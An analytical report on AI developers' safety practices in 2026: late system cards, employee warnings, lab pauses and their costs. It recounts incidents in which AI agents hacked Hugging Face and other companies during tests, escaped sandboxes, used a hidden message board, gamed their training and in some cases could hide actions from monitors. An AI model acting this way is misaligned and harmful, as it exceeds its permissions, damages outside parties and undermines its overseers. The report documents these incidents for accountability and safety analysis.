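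More recent figures are scarce because developers seldom publish how long they test, but OpenAI's timetable for GPT-6 Astra allows a rough estimate. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September after further evaluations, and the company began releasing the model two days later. That left almost four weeks for the extra work, compared with the few days that some testers of o3 had. OpenAI may have spent less time on other models, because Astra was the first it rated Critical and the company was under intense scrutiny after its agents' break-in.

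### Late and missing system cards

Several developers have released a model before reporting on its safety. OpenAI launched its deep research tool in February 2025 and published the system card about three weeks later. Google took about as long with Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring, and xAI took six weeks with Grok 4 that summer. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model.

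Google and OpenAI were among the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to report on all significant new models. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, and OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 also depends on how it classified the model. Neither company clearly broke the promise, which set no deadline and did not define "significant". But a report published three weeks after launch is of little use to anyone deciding at launch whether to rely on the model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a company may be slow to write them up.

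Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The law makes a common practice mandatory, though a developer can still comply with a report that contains little detail. Some developers also amend their reports after publishing them. OpenAI amended its system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) twice in the month of the model's release, adding results from updated alignment tests and information about new agents based on the model. OpenAI dates its amendments, so readers can follow them.

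### Grading the developers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares developers by a common standard. For the December 2025 edition, the institute used public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies to collect evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and plans for keeping control of very capable AI. Eight outside experts then graded each company in each area. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control.

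The index can reveal differences that a reader of a single framework would miss. But the experts mostly grade what companies disclose, so a company that publishes a lot will tend to score higher than one that does the same work and publishes little. A company's grade can also fall because the experts expect more as models become more capable. The graders are independent, but the institute is a campaign group and chooses indicators that reflect what it considers important.

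Inspectors with access to a company can check more than documents. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside. The arrangement includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that some people distrust such groups because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with it.

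### What stays off the page

A company's documents may describe a different model from the one its staff use. In *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, says that developers often run new models internally before testing them thoroughly or switching on their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Developers can have good reasons to test without safeguards, because a safeguard that blocks hacking also hides how well a model can hack. But a reader of the published safety tests would not have known how the companies were using the models.

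Companies also do good work that they don't publicise. A developer may delay a launch by a week to fix a weakness and never mention it, because nobody asked or because the weakness would help an attacker. Promises that a company keeps also attract less attention than those it drops. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months ahead of its target. Newspapers covered the end of the pledge to pause far more widely. A count of broken promises based on the news would therefore make developers look less reliable than they are, while a count based on their own announcements would probably make them look more reliable.

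Even outside reviewers may be unable to publish what they find. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that his company had removed a lot from METR's account of its research, and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown competitors how to go faster. If he is right, competition gives developers a reason to hide evidence from the public, even though it is also a reason for outsiders to inspect them.

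Anthropic used to promise its complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026 it has promised that at least 200 employees will get the complete reports and that the rest will get a version with a few passages removed. It explained that the company was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. The change reduces the risk of a leak, but it also means fewer people can notice if the public version is misleading.

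## What employees and former employees report

People who work at an AI company see decisions that never appear in its published documents, and they often hear the reasons. But each of them sees only part of the company, and some have quarrelled with their managers. Their accounts are more credible when messages from the time support them and when they describe a particular decision rather than a general mood.

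If an employee wants more safety work than the managers do, that disagreement does not by itself show that the company cut corners. It is different if the managers broke a promise, or accepted that a warning was sound but put the schedule first.

### Warnings before the break-in

The most detailed account so far is a New York Times report from late September 2026, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do. According to DT Next's version of the report, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said OpenAI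 added no further security measures.

Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly each time. Employees told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

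OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had acted immediately on flaws outsiders found. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving security and said that OpenAI had slowed some development. In the reply as the newspaper reports it, he does not dispute the exchange with the executives.

The reporters saw the employees' messages, but their account of the executives' answer seems to rest on anonymous workers. The New York Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. However, OpenAI admitted in August that it had left some internal runs unmonitored, which confirms the gap the employees warned about. It is still unclear why executives left it open.

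After an accident, reporters look for the people who predicted it. OpenAI's executives presumably receive many other warnings, some about dangers that never appear, and nobody has published a record of how they handle those. The reason they reportedly gave still matters. If they replied only that the models had to come out on time, they put the schedule ahead of a concern they had not answered. That is much closer to cutting corners than wrongly judging the existing monitoring to be good enough.

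Outside researchers had similar trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July, the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems and potentially read employees' internal messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a non-profit called the Objective-See Foundation reported a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. The report made no progress until one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at OpenAI. These researchers gain publicity by finding flaws, but they had no dispute with a manager. Disorganisation at a fast-growing company could explain their experience as easily as pressure to launch.

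### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an October essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

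Robinson mainly criticises "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. The argument for it is that no company can foresee everything users will do, so it is better to find flaws while models are still too weak to do much harm. Robinson thinks that period has ended and that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

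He blames the company's culture, arguing that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence start from "unimpeded optimism" that they can solve problems as they arise. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the two changes he considers urgent: AI companies should rely more on the safety expertise of other fields, and before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, researchers need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

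OpenAI answered that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

Nuclear power and aviation developed many of the safeguards Robinson admires after accidents, as American nuclear companies did after Three Mile Island. This strengthens his first proposal, since AI companies can copy those safeguards without repeating the accidents. His objection to iterative deployment is also sound for some dangers. Releasing a product and watching for trouble works when users notice a fault and the company can repair it, but it did not help in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test.

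Robinson is among the people best placed to know how much evidence OpenAI had about its models at each launch. But the published accounts of his essay report his judgement of the company's pace and culture and do not identify a particular test that it skipped, so his account is more useful as expert opinion than as first-hand evidence of a specific lapse.

### Leike and Coxon

Jan Leike had made a similar complaint two years earlier. When he resigned as joint leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people raise warnings and whether others act on them. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month,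 which gives sceptics some reason to discount his criticism. But Kahn's sources for his later *Fortune* article confirmed Leike's complaint that the team was short of chips.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were racing to build superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

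He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to be first (NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes the posts at length). If he is right, Anthropic's staff foresee the danger but are in the position of the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which join a race they would rather did not happen.

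Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he had worked there for only four months (Mills, *Scoop*, 2026). His remark that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" was a prediction. He also thought that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. Mistrust between sensible firms has a similar effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

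Many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that he had said "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The article draws on interviews with a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, six of whom said that some staff were urging executives to pause. In November, Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, that researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. But these reports mostly concern whether to build such systems at all, and a company can take every precaution it promised even if many of its staff think the whole project is too dangerous.

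A simple count of departures would also include people who resigned on principle over issues other than safety work. For example, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026).

### People who defend their employer

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied publicly to Coxon. He agreed about the danger, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. But he considered the risk from current models low and believed the company was "trying its best". He and Coxon largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether a responsible person should take part.

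Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. His colleague Mary Phuong advises people to be suspicious of what she says, because the company pays her. Both spoke in a series of video interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped launch OpenAI's coding agent Codex, left the company in 2025 with no apparent quarrel. In an essay that July, *Reflections on OpenAI*, he wrote that safety was more of a priority there than people might guess from reading its critics. He said many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, bioweapons and attacks that trick a model into following hidden instructions. Fewer worked on the possibility that an AI might seek power. He said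 OpenAI had not published most of this work and should publish more. He also wrote that his team built and launched Codex in seven weeks.

French-Owen's account and Leike's can both be true, because a company can employ many people to make its current products safer and still deny chips to a small team working on systems that do not exist yet. Several of the risks French-Owen lists would also embarrass OpenAI or drive away customers, so his account mostly fits Dafoe's view of which safety work competition rewards, with bioweapons as the exception.

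### Who is free to speak

Neither former nor current employees are a representative sample. People who think their employer is careless are more likely to leave, and those who stay depend on it for their salary and often for shares. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the video interviews, acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more willing to take part, and that safety staff are over-represented.

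Until May 2024, OpenAI also gave people who left a strong financial reason to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that it asked them to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

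Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Because of these agreements, the silence of people who left before then is very weak evidence that they had nothing to criticise.

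The law still protects AI workers unevenly. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that California's SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who notices that some test runs are unmonitored would struggle to show a danger of that size. Late amendments also narrowed which employees the law covers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). A federal bill would protect people who report a company's failure to deal with a specific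 danger to public safety, even if that failure is legal. The bill was still waiting for a vote in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, around the beginning of October 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, including in work with an outside group that evaluates models. The researchers dispute this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they say they followed the working norms of the time and discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

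Their letter also contains some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, since people the company had just fired had little reason to flatter it. They wrote that until then staff could disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. Korbak had written in September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

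### Surveys of AI researchers

A good survey could show how common these experiences are, but recent surveys mostly measure how worried researchers are. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 10 percent. That survey had 1,489 respondents, only about a tenth of those contacted. Neither survey shows whether managers listen to researchers' concerns.

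In *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, Mousicos (2026) reports on a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" can mean many people besides the staff of frontier developers, so the study is only weak evidence about what happens there. Hospitals regularly survey their staff anonymously on whether they feel free to question people with more authority. If frontier developers let an outsider ask the same question before and after major launches, the answers would be far more informative than another dozen interviews.

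### A fixed date and an uncertain danger

The e-mails at OpenAI describe a situation that could arise at any developer. The company has set a release date. Someone worries about a danger that may not be real, such as a gap in monitoring that no model is known to have exploited. That person can write to an executive but cannot stop the work. The drawbacks of a delay are certain and immediate, while the harm is only possible, so an executive who asks for proof before delaying will usually go ahead. Thiokol's engineers were in this position on the evening before the Challenger launch. This can happen even when the executive is competent and cares about safety.

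The testers who had less than a week to examine o3 gave the *Financial Times* a similar account, and Robinson's description of the sprint between launches is also similar. Leike's case is somewhat different, because his team was asking for chips that other teams also wanted, and its work would not have delayed a launch.

None of these accounts proves that the release date decided the matter. OpenAI's executives may have thought the danger small and mentioned the schedule because it was the easier answer. Better evidence would be how a company treats a similar warning when no launch is near, or when the person who raises it can stop the work.

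OpenAI has since moved some way toward the second arrangement. Its August rules on alarms put the burden of proof on those who want to continue a run. In late September it also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised concerns. By then the attack on Hugging Face had made the danger obvious and another failure far more damaging. It is less clear whether executives would listen as readily to a warning about something that has never happened.

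## The incidents and pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in a closed environment, with some of their safeguards switched off so that the results would show their full ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also got into four other services.

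### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published in August, describes several earlier signs of trouble.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages this way in early July |
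| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service, which then failed | Staff shut the service down and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alarm | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

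Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not realise until three days later that the intruders were probably its own agents, and it told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI already had safeguards that could have caught the agents. One monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI had mainly used it on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research. Another, which OpenAI recommends to its customers, has a second model review risky actions before the first carries them out. When OpenAI later tried this on records of the attack, the second model flagged most of the dangerous actions. Monitoring the agents, unlike blocking them, would not have spoiled the test.

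OpenAI mainly blames the way it trained and tested the models. Training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating and for probing the systems around them. The test also included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, because agents that could not find a legitimate solution kept looking for another way. OpenAI also admits that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that the agents had a message board, or understand why it mattered. Others had seen the evidence, but it evidently had not reached these leaders.

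METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concludes that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning that might be the last. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's version of the report, so it did not examine how OpenAI's managers handled the signs in May. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have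 the kind of access that plane crash investigators get in the United States.

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. Fixing the known weaknesses was not enough, because faulty software was only part of the problem. Agents that had taken over one internal service were likely to look for another way out, and they began to find one the day after the restart. Some employees say that executives had responded to earlier warnings about monitoring by insisting on speed. It is therefore plausible that schedule pressure played a role here too, although nobody has published evidence that it was the deciding factor.

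### Accidents in other companies' tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start checking its own records two days later. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A letter to the company from US Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have found the break-ins.

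An outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the Claude models did not have to escape to get online. Their instructions had said that the environment was offline. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the correct set-up of the test. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only checked a sample of the records afterwards. In a later analysis, Anthropic added that its checks before release had not shown that the models could behave this badly.

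Meta disclosed a similar accident on 5 August. Its Muse model had hacked another company while Irregular, a security start-up, was testing it, because a set-up mistake had given the model internet access. Google reported on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May. KTVU notes that Google disclosed this only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

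Using a contractor can make such mistakes easier to miss, because the developer may assume the contractor has checked the connection, and the contractor may assume the developer is watching the model. But the developer is still responsible, and OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

Lack of time is also a poor excuse for not checking whether a test is connected to the internet. The check takes almost no effort, and Redwood Research's "rushed reasonable developer" would keep safeguards like that and give up the demanding ones first. The omission looks more like a failure of foresight. Anthropic's account of its training is better evidence of haste. By the spring of 2026, it was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms.

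### What the developers stopped

The table lists the known times in 2026 when a developer paused work or held back a model for safety or security reasons. The companies revealed some of these measures only months later.

| Developer and time | Trigger | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model was learning to game its training | Anthropic discarded three days of training | Training, from an earlier version | Three days' work |
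| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks and accidental training on models' reasoning | Changes to training tasks, for about a month | Repair and testing of existing tasks | Over 10% of tasks withdrawn until fixed |
| Anthropic, spring | Security risks growing faster than defences | Most new product features, until teams met security goals | Work on security, reliability and privacy | About 150 engineers reassigned |
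| OpenAI, before the July attack | A persistent model looked for ways around its restrictions | Internal use of that model | Work on other models | No figure |
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be critically good at hacking | Later-stage training of models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | "Great cost and delays" |
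| Anthropic, August | Its own break-ins | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, for part of the month; riskier training, for several weeks | Other training | No figure |
| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model, which Meta delayed | Other development | No figure |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | Tests of its defences | No figure |
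| OpenAI, late September | A new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, acted without authorisation in tests | The planned October release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | A finished product withheld |
| Anthropic, autumn | Safety measures needed to catch up | General release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | Sales of existing models | "Costly delays" |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to require better security and alignment | The first main stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller experiments | Dozens of engineers moved to safety and security |

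A developer can also hold a model back without calling it a pause. In August, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The table leaves out unreleased models because the reason may not be danger; a model may also be unfinished or too expensive to sell.

OpenAI's first big pause was limited. The company stopped reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results) only for its latest models intended for release. It also kept many Astra runs on hold until they had moved to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed it was tightening its standards generally and not simply reacting to the attack. That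 is partly true, because the evidence about Astra was a separate reason for caution.

The pause was probably too short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI then paused training again and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents still escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet, two months after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it found no easy way for agents to do this while hiding from its monitors, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and ended the September pause on 1 October.

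OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, three weeks after doing so. Rivals that wanted to match its pause would have learned late that it was over. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race can continue because competitors learn late that one of them has stopped. Late news of a restart would also make a promise to pause hard to trust. Outsiders had little means of checking whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses in its internal systems. METR and Redwood Research had found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By the time it announced the restart, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about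 unauthorised activity by its agents.

Anthropic's November delay was different because no accident prompted it. Amodei announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its systems. Amodei admitted that smaller experiments would make up for some, but not most, of the lost time, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

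### Whether the pauses cost a lead

Nobody has shown that any of these pauses let a rival overtake the developer that paused. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two companies might have different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some of its own riskier training for several weeks, so its advantage that month was smaller than its earlier statement implied.

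Longer delays could do a company more harm. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. But rivals also lost time to their own pauses, and a delay to a model still in training may not affect sales for months. Anthropic's rivals may yet gain from the November delay, which had not ended by early December.

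There is no clear evidence that one company's pause caused another's. Anthropic stopped its tests because it had found break-ins of its own, and Meta cited concerns about Muse. But the habit of looking for problems did spread. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, and Meta reported its accident within a week of Anthropic's report.

No regulator is known to have ordered any of the pauses, although outsiders influenced some of them. Hugging Face had already made the July attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept the break-in itself secret. Members of Congress and journalists were also asking questions by the autumn. Outside pressure was much weaker in February and April, when Anthropic made its first changes without telling the public.

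### What the companies say they would do together

That summer, people inside and outside the industry debated a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* explains that the letter asked the world to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary, and that the Hugging Face attack made the debate more urgent. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the letter. Anthropic said in its 31 August post that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for companies to slow down together, as soon as possible.

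OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, largely agreed. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries.

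The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit such evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and gave the delay of Muse as an example of a company acting alone. None of them promised to slow down by a particular amount. Admitting evaluators is useful, but a company can do it without slowing its AI development.

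Amodei's November essay is more specific. He wants American law to require companies to assess risks before they train a new model or use it internally, to have models tested by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and to give evaluators the same access as employees. He would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. He also wants companies to wait before using a new model to develop its successors, so that AI cannot speed up its own improvement without limit. He still rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

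A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system may exceed human intelligence. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) presents OpenAI's statement as an echo of Amodei's call. Both companies want rules that would also bind their competitors, as one would expect if each preferred a slower race but feared slowing down alone.

Without such rules, Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors who want new models quickly, and adds that Amodei may lengthen the period later. If Amodei thinks the danger requires at least 60 days, Anthropic is cutting a corner by its own judgement, even though nobody required it to wait at all.

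Anthropic announced all this less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors were likely to be watching closely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company faces pressure to meet Wall Street's expectations while keeping to its values. That pressure makes the announcement more convincing than a signature on a letter.

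In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Amodei has to believe good management and moderate caution can make AI safe enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of competing while setting a good example. Zvi thinks even Anthropic's best practices fall far short, so a leading company that encourages others to copy them also encourages them to race. His objection depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If careful engineering is enough, Anthropic's example may make the whole industry safer.

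### What the pauses say about competent developers

The pauses are evidence for the view that competent developers stop when the danger requires it, since a company that cared only about speed would not have paused. OpenAI delayed its largest training run while preparing to sell shares, and later shelved a finished model. Anthropic threw away training and spent a month repairing its training tasks before it knew that its models had harmed anyone.

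But OpenAI's conduct in early July is hard to explain if it was responding only to the danger. On 5 July, it found that agents had seized control of one of its internal services, and two days later it was running hacking tests again. On 20 July, it found that the agents had also attacked another company, and it stopped some of its work for weeks. The agents can't have become much more dangerous in those 15 days, but by then a victim had already gone public. Embarrassment need not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had also learned that its repairs had failed, which was a good reason to stop for longer.

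The order of events fits the more cynical view that developers stop only once damage is public. OpenAI's largest pauses came after its July disclosure, and Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests only after learning of its break-ins. Google said nothing until a newspaper called, which also fits, although this was a delay in disclosure rather than in development.

However, the cynical view does not explain what Anthropic did in February and April, or why OpenAI paused internal use of a persistent model before the attack. Anthropic described its early measures only in August, when it had a reason to stress how careful it had been. Some of the measures also improved its products, since customers don't want a model that falsely reports finishing a task. They are therefore weaker evidence about safety work that has no commercial benefit, but they still show that a developer can slow down without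 a public scandal forcing it to.

The cynical view also does not easily explain the decisions to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and to delay Anthropic's next model, since neither followed new publicly known damage. After the events of July, any further accident would have been much more damaging to both companies, so their later caution may be partly a response to the earlier harm. That would still be better than waiting for each new model to cause harm.

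Both views concentrate on what executives do after they recognise a danger. In 2026, several developers failed before that point, because nobody was looking in the right place or because a warning never got beyond junior staff. These seem to be failures of competence, but they also depend on what a company is willing to pay for. Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI extended it to all of its riskier training and tests only after the attack. A developer that spends less on monitoring will notice fewer dangers, and its executives can then sincerely say they have no reason to stop.

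## What safety earns and what carelessness costs

A safety measure that delays a release costs a developer money, but the accident it would have prevented may cost money too. How much care a profit-seeking company takes depends partly on which loss it expects to be larger. Outsiders can now roughly estimate some of these losses because Anthropic had to publish its accounts in a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

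### The price of a month's delay

Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 percent more than in the second (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). At the same growth rate, revenue in the next quarter would be about $24.9 billion. If a late model delayed that growth by one month, revenue would be about $21.9 billion, a loss of $3 billion. The true loss would probably be smaller, because customers would keep buying the existing models while they waited.

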